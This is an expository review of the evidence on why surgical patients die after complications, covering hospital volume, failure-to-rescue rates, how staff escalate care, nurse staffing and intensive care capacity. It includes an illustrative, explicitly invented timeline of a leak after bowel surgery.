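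Operations differ in ways the combined figures don't show. After removal of the pancreas, 38.3% of patients had a major complication at the lowest-volume hospitals and 27.7% at the highest, and the FTR rates were 26.0% and 9.9%. The difference in complication rates accounts for about a quarter of the gap in deaths after a complication. Total mortality was 13.3% at the lowest-volume hospitals and 3.1% at the highest. The difference in FTR rates accounts for roughly half of that gap, the difference in complication rates for about a fifth, and deaths with no recorded complication for the rest.

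Hospitals with similar overall complication rates can also differ in how dangerous those complications are. At the lowest-volume hospitals, 16.7% of patients had lung failure and 10.6% had acute kidney failure, compared with 8.2% and 4.9% at the highest-volume ones. Wound infections and bleeding, which were less often fatal, were somewhat more common at the high-volume hospitals. Low-volume hospitals might therefore have worse FTR rates simply because their patients had more dangerous complications.

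As a rough check, giving both groups the same mix of complications removes only about a seventh of the difference in FTR, because nearly every complication was much deadlier at low volume. Among patients with pneumonia, for example, 37.4% died at low volume and 13.7% at high volume. Differences in prevention may not explain even all of that seventh. Lung failure can be a secondary complication, one that follows from an earlier complication such as pneumonia. If better treatment of the pneumonia would have prevented it, the fault lies in the rescue, although the records show it as another complication.

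Sorting hospitals by volume has its own weakness, because patients at the lowest-volume hospitals were sicker. Among patients having oesophagus operations, 17.0% at those hospitals had three or more other illnesses, compared with 8.5% at the highest-volume hospitals. Ghaferi and colleagues adjusted for recorded illnesses but acknowledged that patients could also differ in unrecorded ones. They thought this was unlikely to change the relative importance of complications and rescue. That is less certain than they suggest, since frailty may well affect survival after a complication more than the chance of having one.

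Studies of other operations had similar results. *Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions* describes an analysis of almost 120,000 Medicare patients who had heart bypass, aortic valve replacement or repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm. Hospital volume was more strongly related to FTR than to complications. The odds of a major complication at the lowest-volume hospitals were only 12% higher for valve replacement and 18% higher for aneurysm repair. *In-hospital mortality and failure to rescue following hepatobiliary surgery in Germany*, a national study of liver and bile duct surgery, reports that complication rates hardly differed by volume, but that after major resections, 29.4% of patients with a complication died at very low-volume hospitals, compared with 21.4% at very high-volume ones.

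But two national or regional studies found the opposite for large hospitals in general. In *Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2014) examined more than 4.3 million planned admissions at 82 public hospitals in New South Wales, Australia. The FTR rate was highest at the biggest hospitals, which are mostly teaching hospitals, and 22% to 43% lower in three groups of smaller ones. In Switzerland, Schwappach and colleagues found that the risk of death after a complication rose with a hospital's total surgical volume.

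These results may be compatible with the American ones, because Ghaferi and colleagues counted how often a hospital did one difficult operation, while the Australian and Swiss researchers measured the size of the whole hospital or surgical service. Big hospitals also receive very ill patients from smaller ones, and the Australian adjustment left out the usual scores for patients' other illnesses. In the Swiss data, hospitals that received more transfers had higher unexplained mortality, but excluding the transferred patients barely changed the hospitals' ranking. The volume studies are good evidence that experienced hospitals rescue more patients after specialised, high-risk surgery, but they do not show that bigger hospitals are better at rescue in general.

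### Ten years of change

Another approach is to ask whether hospitals that reduce their mortality do it through better rescue. Fry and colleagues, a group that included Ghaferi and Dimick, followed 702,268 Medicare patients at 3,404 hospitals from 2005 to 2014. The patients had surgery to repair an abdominal aortic aneurysm or to remove all or part of the colon, a lung or the pancreas. NIHR, a British public funder of health research, has summarized the results.

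| Change from 2005 to 2014 | All hospitals | Fifth that improved most | Fifth that did worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 7.7% to 6.5% | 9.0% to 5.7% | 6.9% to 7.7% |
| Serious complications | 14.8% to 14.4% | 15.2% to 13.5% | 14.6% to 15.4% |
| FTR | 22.9% to 20.3% | 25.2% to 18.9% | 21.5% to 22.3% |

According to the summary, failure to rescue explained 64% of the variation in mortality over time and serious complications explained 4% to 7%, leaving about 30% unexplained. Based on the equation, much of the unexplained variation should come from deaths with no recorded serious complication.

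The shared-numerator objection applies here too, because Fry and colleagues sorted hospitals by the change in their mortality. The hospitals that improved most started out worse than average, and the ones that did worst started out better, which is a typical sign of luck. Some of these hospitals must have had an unusually bad or good first few years and then returned to normal. Luck could matter because the average hospital had only about 206 patients in the whole decade, or 21 a year, of whom one or two died each year. The 64% is therefore weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests.

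The national trend does not have this problem because it involves no sorting. FTR fell by 2.6 percentage points and serious complications by only 0.4, so better rescue accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in deaths after a serious complication. But the share of all patients who died after a serious complication fell only from about 3.4% to 2.9%, while total mortality fell by 1.2 points. On these figures, about 60% of the improvement came from patients with no recorded serious complication. Healthier patients, safer operations or uncoded complications could all have contributed.

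NIHR attributes the fall in deaths to better management of complications rather than to fewer complications. Complications did stay almost level, but better rescue directly accounts for only about a third of the total fall. This is compatible with the 64%, because that figure describes differences between hospitals in how much they changed, while the one-third figure is FTR's share of the average change.

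### Emergencies, injuries and other countries

The English study of bowel surgery at first seems the clearest counterexample. Peacock and colleagues divided hospitals into low-, medium- and high-mortality groups and found no difference in FTR between them (P = 0.770). They concluded that efforts to reduce deaths should focus on avoiding complications.

The evidence for this is weak. Among the 188 hospitals that did at least ten of these operations, adjusted mortality varied no more than chance would predict, so there was little real variation for FTR to explain. The average hospital in that group had at most 34 patients and five or six deaths. The result is also hard to reconcile with the equation. The three groups differed in adjusted mortality by design, so at least one of C, F and U should have differed too, and 83% of the deaths followed a recorded complication. One possible reason is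 that the comparison of FTR adjusted for hospital factors as well as for patients' illnesses. If the researchers adjusted for whether a consultant was present, which they had data on, they may have removed some of the real difference in rescue between hospitals.

Peacock and colleagues cite an American study of emergency bowel operations in which FTR was significantly higher at high-mortality hospitals. They also cite a study of aortic aneurysm surgery in which no hospital was significantly worse on FTR. (They say this study was done in England, but according to its title it was done in the Netherlands.) The best conclusion for English emergency surgery is that nobody has shown a difference in rescue between hospitals, though there may be one.

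Injured patients provide a more informative exception. In Japan, Abe, Komori and colleagues (2020), in *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, studied 184,214 people who survived at least two days in hospital after an injury. Only about half of them had an operation in the first round of treatment, so this is not strictly a surgical study. Comparing the 40 hospitals with the highest adjusted mortality and the 39 with the lowest, Abe and colleagues found differences in all the rates at once:

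| | High-mortality hospitals | Low-mortality hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Complications | 14.2% | 11.2% |
| FTR | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| Deaths among patients with no complication | 3.6% | 1.9% |

Abe and colleagues published the underlying counts, so the split does not depend on multiplying adjusted rates. FTR accounts for 72% of the gap in deaths after a complication, and complications for 28%. But 56% of the total gap comes from patients with no recorded complication, so FTR accounts for only 31% of the total. Abe and colleagues ranked hospitals by deaths, so chance inflates FTR's share here as well, though less than in the American studies, because these hospitals averaged over 1,000 patients each. A person with a severe head injury can die of the injury itself, without any complication, so rescue from complications could never explain as much in trauma as it does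 after planned surgery.

Comparisons between countries mostly point to rescue as the explanation for differences in mortality, but they depend heavily on who records the complications. *Surgical outcomes research in LMICs* (Jaraczewski, Diehl and colleagues, 2025), a review of surgery in low- and middle-income countries, describes the International Surgical Outcomes Study, which covered seven days of planned surgery in 27 countries, with 44,814 patients. In poorer countries, 11.1% of patients had complications, and 3.3% of those with complications died. In rich countries, the figures were 19.8% and 2.6%.

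The FTR rate was higher in the poorer countries, which people often cite as evidence of worse rescue there. But total mortality was slightly lower in those countries, at 0.4% against 0.5%, entirely because of their lower complication rate. Their patients were also younger and healthier. If staff there missed some mild complications, the true FTR rate could even be lower than in the rich countries. For example, with a true complication rate of 15%, the same number of deaths would give an FTR rate of about 2.4%. Jaraczewski and colleagues also warn that differences in monitoring may have biased the results.

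A later study in their review, GlobalSurg 3, is harder to dismiss. It followed 15,958 patients in 82 countries for 30 days after surgery for breast, bowel or stomach cancer. Rates of major complications, which are harder to overlook than mild ones, were similar in rich and poorer countries. But patients who had a major complication were up to five times as likely to die in the poorer countries, and later-stage cancer explained only part of the difference in mortality.

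### A threefold range and 3.4% of the variance

In the 2026 Swiss study, differences between hospitals accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in deaths, which is compatible with the study's 3.1-fold range in the odds of death. For a patient with an average risk of 18%, that range corresponds to a risk of about 11% at the best hospital and 28% at the worst. Chance affects this range less than it affects the rankings by mortality, because the statistical model pulls the results of small hospitals toward the average.

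The 3.4%, by contrast, measures how much the hospital contributes to the difference between one patient who dies and another who lives. Age, the type of complication and chance matter far more. An 86-year-old in shock is in much greater danger at the best hospital than a 40-year-old with a blood clot at the worst. The 64% from Fry and colleagues is a share of the variation between hospitals in how their mortality changed. A percentage "explained by failure to rescue" is therefore unclear unless the writer says what it is a percentage of.

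Schwappach and colleagues estimated that 1,045 more deaths occurred over five years than would have if the worse hospitals had performed at the average level. This excess is 14.7% of the deaths after the complications they counted. Those complications were involved in 55.1% of all surgical deaths, so the excess is about 8% of all surgical deaths. Two hospitals accounted for 39% of the excess. Bringing the worse hospitals up to average would therefore save a worthwhile number of lives but would not prevent most surgical deaths. Raising every hospital to the level of the best would save more. Schwappach and colleagues acknowledge that the excess may partly reflect differences in coding or in patients' illness that the model missed.

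The Swiss study shows that hospitals differ in how often they rescue patients who have these complications. It includes only patients who already had a complication, so it doesn't compare the contribution of rescue with that of prevention.

### Explaining variation and choosing a target

Complication rates can vary widely between hospitals even when they are similar at the best and worst hospitals in a ranking by mortality, because such a ranking shows only whether complications rise and fall with deaths. Ou and colleagues ranked Australian hospitals separately on each outcome and found wide ranges in all of them. Among 22 mid-sized hospitals, the worst fifth had 5.3 times the adjusted complication rate of the best fifth, while FTR differed by a factor of 2.5. Among the 14 largest, the factors were 1.8 and 2.3. Some of this variation must come from differences in patients, since about a third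 of the admissions in the study had kidney failure as the main diagnosis and these were probably not spread evenly across hospitals. Still, the range is wide enough that some hospitals could probably prevent more complications than they do.

Preventing complications could save as many lives as improving rescue, even if complication rates were identical everywhere. Suppose that 20% of patients have a complication at every hospital, that FTR ranges from 5% to 15% with an average of 10%, and that nobody dies without a complication. Mortality then ranges from 1% to 3%, and FTR explains all of the variation. If every hospital became as good at rescue as the best one, average mortality would fall from 2% to 1%. It would fall by the same amount if every hospital halved its complications and rescued no better than before, and this would also spare other patients complications that they would have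 survived.

The variation is evidence that improvement is possible. If 5% of patients with complications die at some hospitals and 15% die at others, and the patients are alike, the second group of hospitals can presumably learn something from the first. When the complication rate is the same everywhere, there is no better hospital to learn from. The rate may be as low as anyone can make it, or every hospital may be making the same mistake, and comparing hospitals can't show which.

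The equation does show how many lives a given improvement would save. Cutting F by one percentage point prevents C deaths per 100 patients, where C is a fraction such as 0.55. Preventing one complication lowers a patient's risk from F to U at best, and probably by less, because patients who develop complications tend to be more ill already. In the English bowel study, reducing FTR by a tenth would save about 13 lives per 1,000 patients, and preventing a tenth of the complications would save up to 10. This gives Peacock and colleagues a better argument for prevention than their finding about FTR. More than half of their patients had a complication, and preventing a tenth of those complications would save just as many lives if every hospital in England had the same complication rate.

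## How complications are noticed and escalated, and where this fails

Comparisons between hospitals show that patients with similar complications die more often in some hospitals than in others, but they don't show what staff did in the hours before a death. A leak after bowel surgery is a good example for examining those hours because it often starts with mild signs and leaves time for treatment.

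When surgeons remove a piece of bowel, they usually join the two ends. If the join leaks, bowel contents escape into the abdomen and cause an infection. *Clinical Burden of Anastomotic Leak After Elective Colorectal Cancer Surgery* (2026) reports leaks in 55 of 943 patients who had planned cancer operations at five specialist hospitals. *Diagnosis, treatment, and consequences of anastomotic leakage in colorectal surgery* (Gessler, Eriksson and Angenete, 2017) reports leaks in 60 of 600 patients at a Swedish hospital, where some operations were emergencies and some were for conditions other than cancer.

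### One leak, hour by hour

The patient in this timeline is invented. He is 68, and four days ago surgeons removed part of his bowel because of cancer.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | A nurse takes his pulse, which is 102, up from 84 the evening before. His belly hurts more and he doesn't want breakfast. |
| 10:00 | His pulse is 108. The nurse is worried and pages the junior doctor. |
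| 11:30 | The junior doctor examines him, thinks his bowel is just slow to start working again, and orders a blood test. |
| 14:30 | The test shows a lot of inflammation. The junior doctor calls the senior surgeon, who is operating on someone else. |
| 17:00 | The senior surgeon arrives and orders a scan. |
| 19:00 | The scan shows a leak. |
| 22:00 | The second operation begins. |

Sixteen hours pass between the first sign and the operation, although no single wait is longer than four hours, each has an ordinary explanation, and everyone eventually does the right thing.

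At six in the morning, this man looks much like a patient who is recovering normally. *The post-discharge anastomotic leak clock* (Noaman, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) lists growing pain, loss of appetite, tiredness and a fast pulse among the early signs of a leak, but all of these are common after any large operation. Painkillers can hide the pain, and drugs that lower temperature can hide a fever. Blood tests have a similar problem. According to *The Value of C-Reactive Protein and Peritoneal Cytokines as Early Predictors*, a raised result in the first few days may reflect only the body's normal inflammatory response to the operation.

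A sign can be useful and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients have a leak, and on the fourth day 6 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90 have a fast pulse. Three-quarters of the patients with a fast pulse then have no leak. A surgeon who has answered many calls about a fast pulse will have learned that it usually means nothing serious.

Next, someone has to take the patient's observations. Patient Safety Solutions' *Failure to Escalate* (2015) describes how Johnston and colleagues watched surgical wards at three London hospitals for 42 hours and divided escalation into 33 steps. They then used a survey and an expert panel to identify 18 hazardous failures and score the risk of each. For nurses, the hazards included short staffing, vital signs that nobody took or copied correctly, and patients with dementia who could not describe their symptoms. The scores reflect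 expert judgment, so they don't measure how often nurses miss a reading.

Someone then has to work out what the observations mean. The junior doctor in the timeline has the right information but misinterprets it. An early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, can help, but it can't identify their cause. *From Recognition to Prevention* (2026), a review of bowel surgery, advises doctors to suspect a leak in any patient who fails to progress as expected.

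Blood tests are more useful for ruling out a leak than for confirming one. The level of C-reactive protein in the blood rises with inflammation, and Noaman and colleagues cite approximate thresholds of 159 milligrams per litre on the third day after surgery, 114 on the fourth and 109 on the fifth. A result below that day's threshold makes a leak less likely. The trend may matter more than any single result, because the level should fall as a patient recovers.

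Scans can also miss leaks. In Gessler and colleagues' study, 44 of the 60 patients with a leak had a CT scan of the abdomen, and 11 of those scans (25%) at first showed no leak. A missed leak may be worse than no scan, because a negative result gives the doctor a good reason to stop looking. Gessler and colleagues suggest operating sooner in some cases instead of scanning. Surgeons who found the leak by operating did so after an average of 4.3 days, compared with 9.3 days for other methods. But the first group had only seven patients, the difference could be due to chance, and those patients may have been more obviously ill.

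All 60 patients were diagnosed an average of 8.8 days after the operation (range 2 to 42). Noaman and colleagues cite a median of 6.9 days from a combined analysis of 25 studies. A join can hold for a week before it leaks, and nobody knows exactly when a leak began, so these figures don't measure delays in recognition.

Delays in calling someone more senior have been counted more directly than failures at the other steps. *A systematic review to identify the factors that affect failure to rescue*, which Johnston's group published in 2015, covered 42 articles. Escalation was late for 20.7% to 47.1% of patients, and four studies linked the delay to higher mortality. Rates this high are possible even with fairly reliable staff. If a rescue depends on five steps and each goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only 59% of the time.

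The senior doctor then has to come. The London analysis listed difficulty reaching senior doctors as a hazard, along with a lack of intensive care beds and of operating theatres at night. Again, the researchers rated how dangerous each problem was but did not count the patients it affected.

### If the patient has gone home

Many patients now leave hospital within days of bowel surgery, so the first signs of a complication may appear at home. There, nobody routinely checks the patient's pulse, and the patient has to decide whether the pain is normal. In the Swedish study, doctors diagnosed 12 of the 60 leaks only after the patient had been readmitted.

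According to Noaman and colleagues, discharge instructions often list warning signs but omit who will review them, how quickly someone should act, and where the patient should go. A family doctor, an emergency department and the surgical team may each assume that another is responsible. Noaman and colleagues propose that hospitals record each patient's condition at discharge, contact higher-risk patients within 24 to 48 hours, and make a named surgical team responsible for every alert. They say this model still needs testing. Small studies have shown that patients will accept monitoring at home, but not that it prevents deaths.

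A February 2026 study by Savitch, Lagisetty and Suwanabol supports the concern about late diagnosis. It used records of 39,175 colon operations, mostly on men, from US veterans' hospitals. According to a summary by Noaman and colleagues, patients whose infection was diagnosed only after sepsis had set in were more likely to need another operation, and more likely to die, than those diagnosed earlier.

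Late diagnosis may have caused some of those deaths, but a fast-moving infection would produce the same pattern. Such an infection causes sepsis before staff have much chance to find it, and it is more dangerous however quickly they respond. The records also couldn't identify leaks directly, so the researchers counted deep infections around the operated organ instead. Medical Dialogues' *Early Detection and Timely Management of Anastomotic Leak Improves Survival* notes that the data lacked details of scans, treatments and the timing of interventions. Without those details, we can't tell whether staff missed the problem or knew about it and acted slowly.

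### How one complication leads to others

An untreated leak soon affects organs far from the bowel. As the infection spreads, blood vessels widen and blood pressure falls, so the kidneys receive less blood and may stop working. A swollen, painful belly makes it hard to breathe deeply or cough, so parts of the lungs collapse and are more easily infected. The heart has to beat faster while it gets less oxygen. By this stage, the patient needs treatment for these other organs as well as closure of the leak.

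In the Swedish study, 70% of the patients with a leak had at least three other complications, compared with 1.5% of those without one. Breathing complications affected 21.7% of patients with a leak and 0.7% of those without, and kidney failure affected 6.7% and 0.4%. Poor health before the operation doesn't obviously explain this, because leaks were about as common in patients rated fitter on the anaesthetists' standard scale (10.4%) as in those rated less fit (9.5%). The figures don't show what happened first, so a few of the other complications may have come before the leak.

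If rescue means interrupting such a chain, hospitals that are good at it should have fewer secondary complications. Wakeam, Hyder and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Hospital-level variation in secondary complications after surgery*, using American registry data on 524,860 patients who had one of 62 planned operations. They counted how often each of five common first complications was followed by another. They then compared the fifth of hospitals with the highest adjusted rate of secondary complications to the fifth with the lowest.

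| First complication | Had a secondary complication, highest fifth | Had a secondary complication, lowest fifth | Died, highest fifth | Died, lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 57.99% | 22.93% | 10.41% | 6.20% |
| Heart attack | 64.45% | 23.86% | 18.25% | 9.65% |
| Infection at the site of surgery | 58.98% | 14.81% | 2.75% | 0.82% |

Secondary complications also varied widely after urinary infections (38.41% against 8.60%) and after bleeding or transfusion (27.14% against 12.88%).

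The differences are large enough to account for the whole gap in deaths. Suppose that patients with pneumonia have one risk of death if another complication follows and a lower risk if none does, and that both risks are the same at every hospital. The figures in the table then imply risks of about 15.5% and 3.4%, which are plausible. This doesn't prove that secondary complications cause the gap, because two freely chosen risks can fit most pairs of figures.

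Wakeam and colleagues sorted hospitals by secondary complications rather than deaths, which mostly avoids the bias in the earlier rankings by mortality. The two measures probably still overlap, because a dying patient often has a cardiac arrest or goes into shock first, and either can count as a secondary complication. A hospital with more deaths will then have more secondary complications even if it is no worse at stopping the early ones.

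Records can also list complications in a different order from the one in which they occurred. If a leak begins on day five and causes pneumonia on day six, but doctors find the leak only on day seven, the pneumonia will appear to have come first. Part of a high secondary rate may therefore come from late recognition of the original problem. Knowing this would still help a hospital, but late recognition needs different corrections from poor treatment of pneumonia.

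### Why staff do not call

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 41 staff at three London hospitals for *Escalation of care and failure to rescue* (2014). Most thought supervision and escalation were problematic where they worked. Their most common complaints were unclear rules about when to call and senior surgeons who were hard to reach. They preferred mobile phones and direct conversation to pagers, which leave the caller waiting for an answer.

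Patient Safety Solutions reports that some junior doctors avoided calling a senior because they feared humiliation or criticism, while others were too confident in their own judgment. Frightened doctors know that the patient needs help, so they may call if the senior is more approachable. That won't work for overconfident doctors, who see no reason to call, so someone else has to check on their patients.

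Hierarchy can hold up a warning at more than one level. In the London analysis of hazards, nurses feared criticism from junior doctors, just as the juniors feared it from their seniors. A nurse's worry about a leak may have to get past both levels before it reaches anyone who can operate. Nurses in the interviews also complained that the criteria for calling did not include being worried, so a nurse who strongly suspected a problem had no official reason to call if the patient's readings were normal. However, only six of the 41 people interviewed were ward nurses, even though ward nurses do much of the noticing.

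Staff also could not always tell who was in charge of a patient or whom to call, because European limits on working hours had divided care among more doctors. A ward with changing teams therefore needs an explicit rule about who is responsible for each patient. The confusion is not an argument for longer shifts, since the limits presumably reduced tiredness too.

*Failure events in transition of care for surgical patients* (Helling, Martin and Martin, 2014) shows how risky a change of team can be. The paper covers nearly 100 surgical patients whom staff moved to intensive care after their condition worsened on a ward. Nine in ten had already been in intensive care during the same stay before moving to an ordinary ward, according to *Study: Surgical Failure More Likely for Emergency, Post-ICU Patients* (Becker's Hospital Review). Breathing problems caused 69% of the failures, and 27% of the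 patients died.

A ward team that has just taken over a patient doesn't know how he looked yesterday, so they have more trouble seeing that he is getting worse. But the researchers suspected that some patients had left intensive care too early, and for those patients a perfect handover would not have been enough. The study also did not compare these patients with those who made the same move and recovered, so the nine-in-ten figure does not measure how dangerous the move is.

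For *Interpersonal And Organizational Dynamics Are Key Drivers Of Failure To Rescue*, Smith, Wells and colleagues (2018) interviewed staff at five Michigan hospitals, some with high rescue rates and some with low ones. Staff named five influences on rescue: teamwork, taking action, recognition, communication, and psychological safety (the belief that one can speak up without being punished). They agreed almost unanimously on the need to fix late recognition of complications and poor communication between professions, including staff feeling unable to express a concern.

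This agreement makes the two problems credible, but it weakens the claim in the title. If staff at good and bad hospitals describe the same problems, the interviews don't establish that those problems separate the two groups. That would require measuring how often the problems occur in each group. *Failure to Rescue and Lung Resections for Lung Cancer*, a 2025 review, does conclude that hospitals which encourage staff to raise concerns rescue more patients than hierarchical ones. But the two kinds of hospital are likely to differ in other ways, including their experience with the operation.

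### Not noticing, and noticing without calling

The woman with the clot in her lungs died because staff did not recognize the signs, whereas Mrs C's resident noticed the problem but had to persuade a doubtful surgeon. Most of the available counts combine failures to recognize deterioration with failures to respond to it. The 2015 review by Johnston's group uses "escalate care" to mean both recognizing and responding, so its range of 20.7% to 47.1% includes both kinds of failure. *Human factors in escalating acute ward care* likewise cites a national British database in which 7% of incident reports involved a failure "to act or recognise".

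In Helling's study, nurses identified 54% of the failures and doctors on their rounds identified 34%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The other 12% came to attention through an emergency call, for example after a cardiac arrest, and those patients were more likely to die. Staff therefore noticed nearly nine in ten cases before an emergency call, but we can't tell from these percentages how long the patients had been getting worse. Helling and colleagues also linked delays in escalation to staff not detecting how severe the illness was. Like the junior doctor in the timeline, these staff could see that a patient was unwell but misjudged the danger.

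Leaks can also be missed, because scans can come back negative and symptoms can resemble normal recovery, and some are diagnosed only after readmission. *How human factors affect escalation of care* cites a finding that 32% of the cases of severe harm and death reported to Britain's National Patient Safety Agency involved diagnostic errors or deterioration that staff did not adequately recognize. That figure covers all kinds of patients and depends on what staff chose to report.

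There is also good evidence that some staff notice a problem and still don't call for help. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate as per the early warning*, a 2021 review, covers 18 studies of this behaviour from seven countries, in hospitals that used a warning score to decide when staff should call. One of its themes was how the rapid response team, a group of specialists who come to the ward when called, treats the people who call it. But some staff who ignore a score may sincerely believe that the patient is fine, because they think the score is wrong. Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019), in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, spent 55 hours observing two hospital sites and found nurses who doubted that the scores were accurate.

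On balance, the evidence points more to staff failing to recognize complications than to staff noticing them and staying silent. The common failure seems to be misjudging what the signs mean rather than failing to record them. This conclusion is tentative because silence is hard to measure, since a patient's chart looks the same whether a nurse was worried and said nothing or noticed nothing. Researchers have also rarely tried to measure it. Uramatsu, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer*, reviewed 52 studies and found that few measured skills such as communication and teamwork, and none examined stress or fatigue.

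Burke, Downey and Almoudaris (2022), in *Failure to Rescue Deteriorating Patients*, reviewed 52 articles on ways to improve rescue and sorted them by the same three stages of recognition, escalation and response. They identified six kinds of improvement, and PSNet lists four under recognition, one under escalation and one under response. This distribution shows where researchers have looked for solutions, which may differ from where rescue most often fails.

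Comparing patients who lived with patients who died doesn't settle the matter either. A retrospective review published in 2025 compared the care of patients who avoided intensive care with that of patients who went there after deteriorating on a ward. It covered 390 records, most of them from medical rather than surgical patients. Reviewers scored both care and escalation higher for the patients who died than for those who survived. The patients who died were also older and sicker, with more obviously abnormal readings. Staff respond well to a patient who is plainly in danger, so a simple comparison can make good escalation look harmful.

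The distinction between the two failures matters most when a hospital decides what to change. In the timeline, hourly pulse checks would have shortened the man's first wait, which lasted four hours, but not the two and a half hours he spent waiting for a surgeon who already knew about him and was operating on someone else.

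## What lets a hospital respond in time

Even if the nurse and the junior doctor had acted faster, the man with the leak would still have needed a free surgeon, an anaesthetist, theatre nurses and an operating theatre, as well as an intensive care bed if he got worse.

Suppose staff call for help in time for 90 of every 100 patients with a dangerous complication, and the hospital can act promptly on 60% of those calls. Then 54 patients get timely treatment. Calling in time for all 100 would raise that to 60, while acting promptly on 90% of the original calls instead would raise it to 81. A hospital with plenty of free surgeons but poor observation of patients would gain more from improving observation.

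Few records show whether a surgeon or a bed was free on a given night, so researchers have mostly compared hospitals by recorded features, such as the number of nurses or intensive care beds.

### Nurses

Nurses matter for response as well as recognition, because they give drugs and fluids and monitor whether treatment works. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) combined a survey of 10,184 nurses with the records of 232,342 surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Nurses reported how many patients they cared for on their last shift, and the hospital averages ranged from about four to eight. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of failure to rescue, after adjusting for patients' illnesses and for the hospital's size, teaching status and technology.

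On this estimate, staffing every hospital at eight patients per nurse instead of four would mean 18.2 more deaths per 1,000 patients with complications (margin of error 7.7 to 28.7). That is about 980 more deaths among the 53,813 patients who had complications. The separate estimate for all surgical patients, 5.0 more deaths per 1,000, comes to about 1,160. The study followed Silber's rule of counting every death as following a complication, so the two totals should match if staffing affects only rescue. The gap of 180 deaths may mean that overworked nurses also prevent fewer complications, but both margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be noise.

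More direct evidence that nurses prevent complications comes from *Nurse understaffing associated with adverse outcomes for surgical admissions* (Meredith, Turner and colleagues, 2024). They studied 213,910 admissions in four English hospital organisations and compared each ward with its own average, which avoids comparing rich hospitals with poor ones. Each day of below-average registered nurse staffing in the first five days of an admission was associated with a 9% higher risk of death. When the share of such days rose by ten percentage points, the odds of pneumonia rose by 6% and the odds of deep vein thrombosis by 5%. They did not calculate an FTR rate, so their figures don't show how many of the extra deaths came from extra complications and how many from worse rescue.

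Both studies show only an association. Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that poor outcomes might lead to low staffing, for instance because nurses leave a hospital where patients do badly. Hospitals that can afford more nurses can also afford other things that may improve outcomes. The English study's design addresses much of this, but it measured staffing in hours per patient, so a day could count as understaffed because the ward was full. Scans may also be slower and doctors busier when a ward is full.

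Later estimates of the effect vary widely. *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* gives a typical estimate of a 6% rise in the odds of death per additional patient. *Association of hospital nursing and postsurgical sepsis* reports 2% for surgical patients, and *Patient outcomes and cost savings associated with hospital safe nurse staffing legislation* reports 16%. In *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, a systematic review, seven of twelve studies linked more registered nurses to lower mortality, mostly with small effects.

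The meta-analysis *The association of registered nurse staffing levels and patient outcomes* gives an odds ratio of 0.84 for failure to rescue with each additional full-time nurse per patient day. An additional nurse per patient day is a much larger increase in staffing than one fewer patient per nurse, since going from five patients per nurse to four gives each patient only about 1.2 more hours of nursing a day.

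A change in policy in Denmark comes closer to testing cause. Friedrich and Hackmann (2021), in *The Returns to Nursing*, studied a parental leave programme that cut the number of hospital nurses by 15%. Poor outcomes could not have caused that shortage. Readmissions after heart attacks rose sharply, but Friedrich and Hackmann found no evidence of more deaths in hospital. (Deaths in nursing homes did rise.)

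The result doesn't rule out an effect as small as the one in Pennsylvania. A 15% cut takes a nurse from 5 patients to about 5.9, and for that change Aiken's estimate predicts only about a 6% rise in the odds of death. The Danish study also didn't measure failure to rescue after surgery. More nurses probably do improve rescue, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Intensive care and specialists

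A patient whose lungs or kidneys are failing needs machines and constant attention that an ordinary ward can't provide. Kyle Sheetz, Justin Dimick and Amir Ghaferi (2016) examined how intensive care capacity and other hospital features affected rescue among 1,945,802 Medicare patients who had one of six high-risk general or vascular operations between 2007 and 2010. Hospitals with more than 20 intensive care beds had lower odds of death after a complication, by a factor of 1.09 to 1.62 depending on the operation.

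This is also an association, and a count of beds is a crude measure of capacity because it doesn't include how many are free or whether there are nurses to staff them. The systematic review of staffing describes one study in which intensive care patients were 3.5 times as likely to die when each nurse had more than 2.5 patients as when each had fewer than one. That comparison is between two extremes, so it doesn't show what a modest change in staffing would do.

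Some complications need a particular specialist. An interventional radiologist, for example, uses live images to guide a needle or thin tube into the body, and can drain an abscess or block a bleeding artery without another operation. This can matter a great deal for a patient too weak for more surgery.

The evidence that such access lowers FTR is thin. Uramatsu and colleagues link early imaging to better rescue after pancreatic surgery, but they did not pool the results or formally assess the studies for bias. Sheetz and colleagues reported effects for four hospital features, none of which directly measures interventional radiology. One, "high technology", changed the odds by a factor of 1.08 to 1.58. In the Pennsylvania study, that label meant that a hospital did open-heart surgery or major transplants, which doesn't show whether a radiologist will come in at night.

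### When the residents left

In February 2024, more than 95% of South Korea's residents resigned in protest at a government plan to admit many more medical students. *Impact of Residents’ Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared patients at one teaching hospital before and after the resignation. Senior surgeons did all the operations in both years, so the resignation mainly changed who looked after patients following surgery.

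Before the change, one resident covered the ward and another covered intensive care, with a more senior doctor at home as backup. Afterwards, one consultant covered both, although physician assistants took the first calls and nurses had written protocols to follow for non-urgent problems. Combining the two jobs makes it more likely that the doctor will be busy when a call comes. Suppose each job keeps a doctor busy for 30% of the night. The chance that a call reaches a busy doctor then rises from 30% with separate doctors to 60% with one doctor doing both jobs.

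The table adds up the quarterly figures that Lee and colleagues published for 20 February to 30 November of each year.

| | 2023, with residents | 2024, without residents |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 422 | 259 |
| Patients with a complication | 137 (32.5%) | 93 (35.9%) |
| Deaths in hospital after a complication | 14 | 18 |
| FTR | 10.2% | 19.4% |
| Deaths within 30 days | 13 (3.1%) | 11 (4.2%) |

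After adjustment, the odds of failure to rescue were 3.64 times as high without residents, with a margin of error from 1.33 to 9.98. The odds of a complication were 1.5 times as high, so it seems prevention was worse too.

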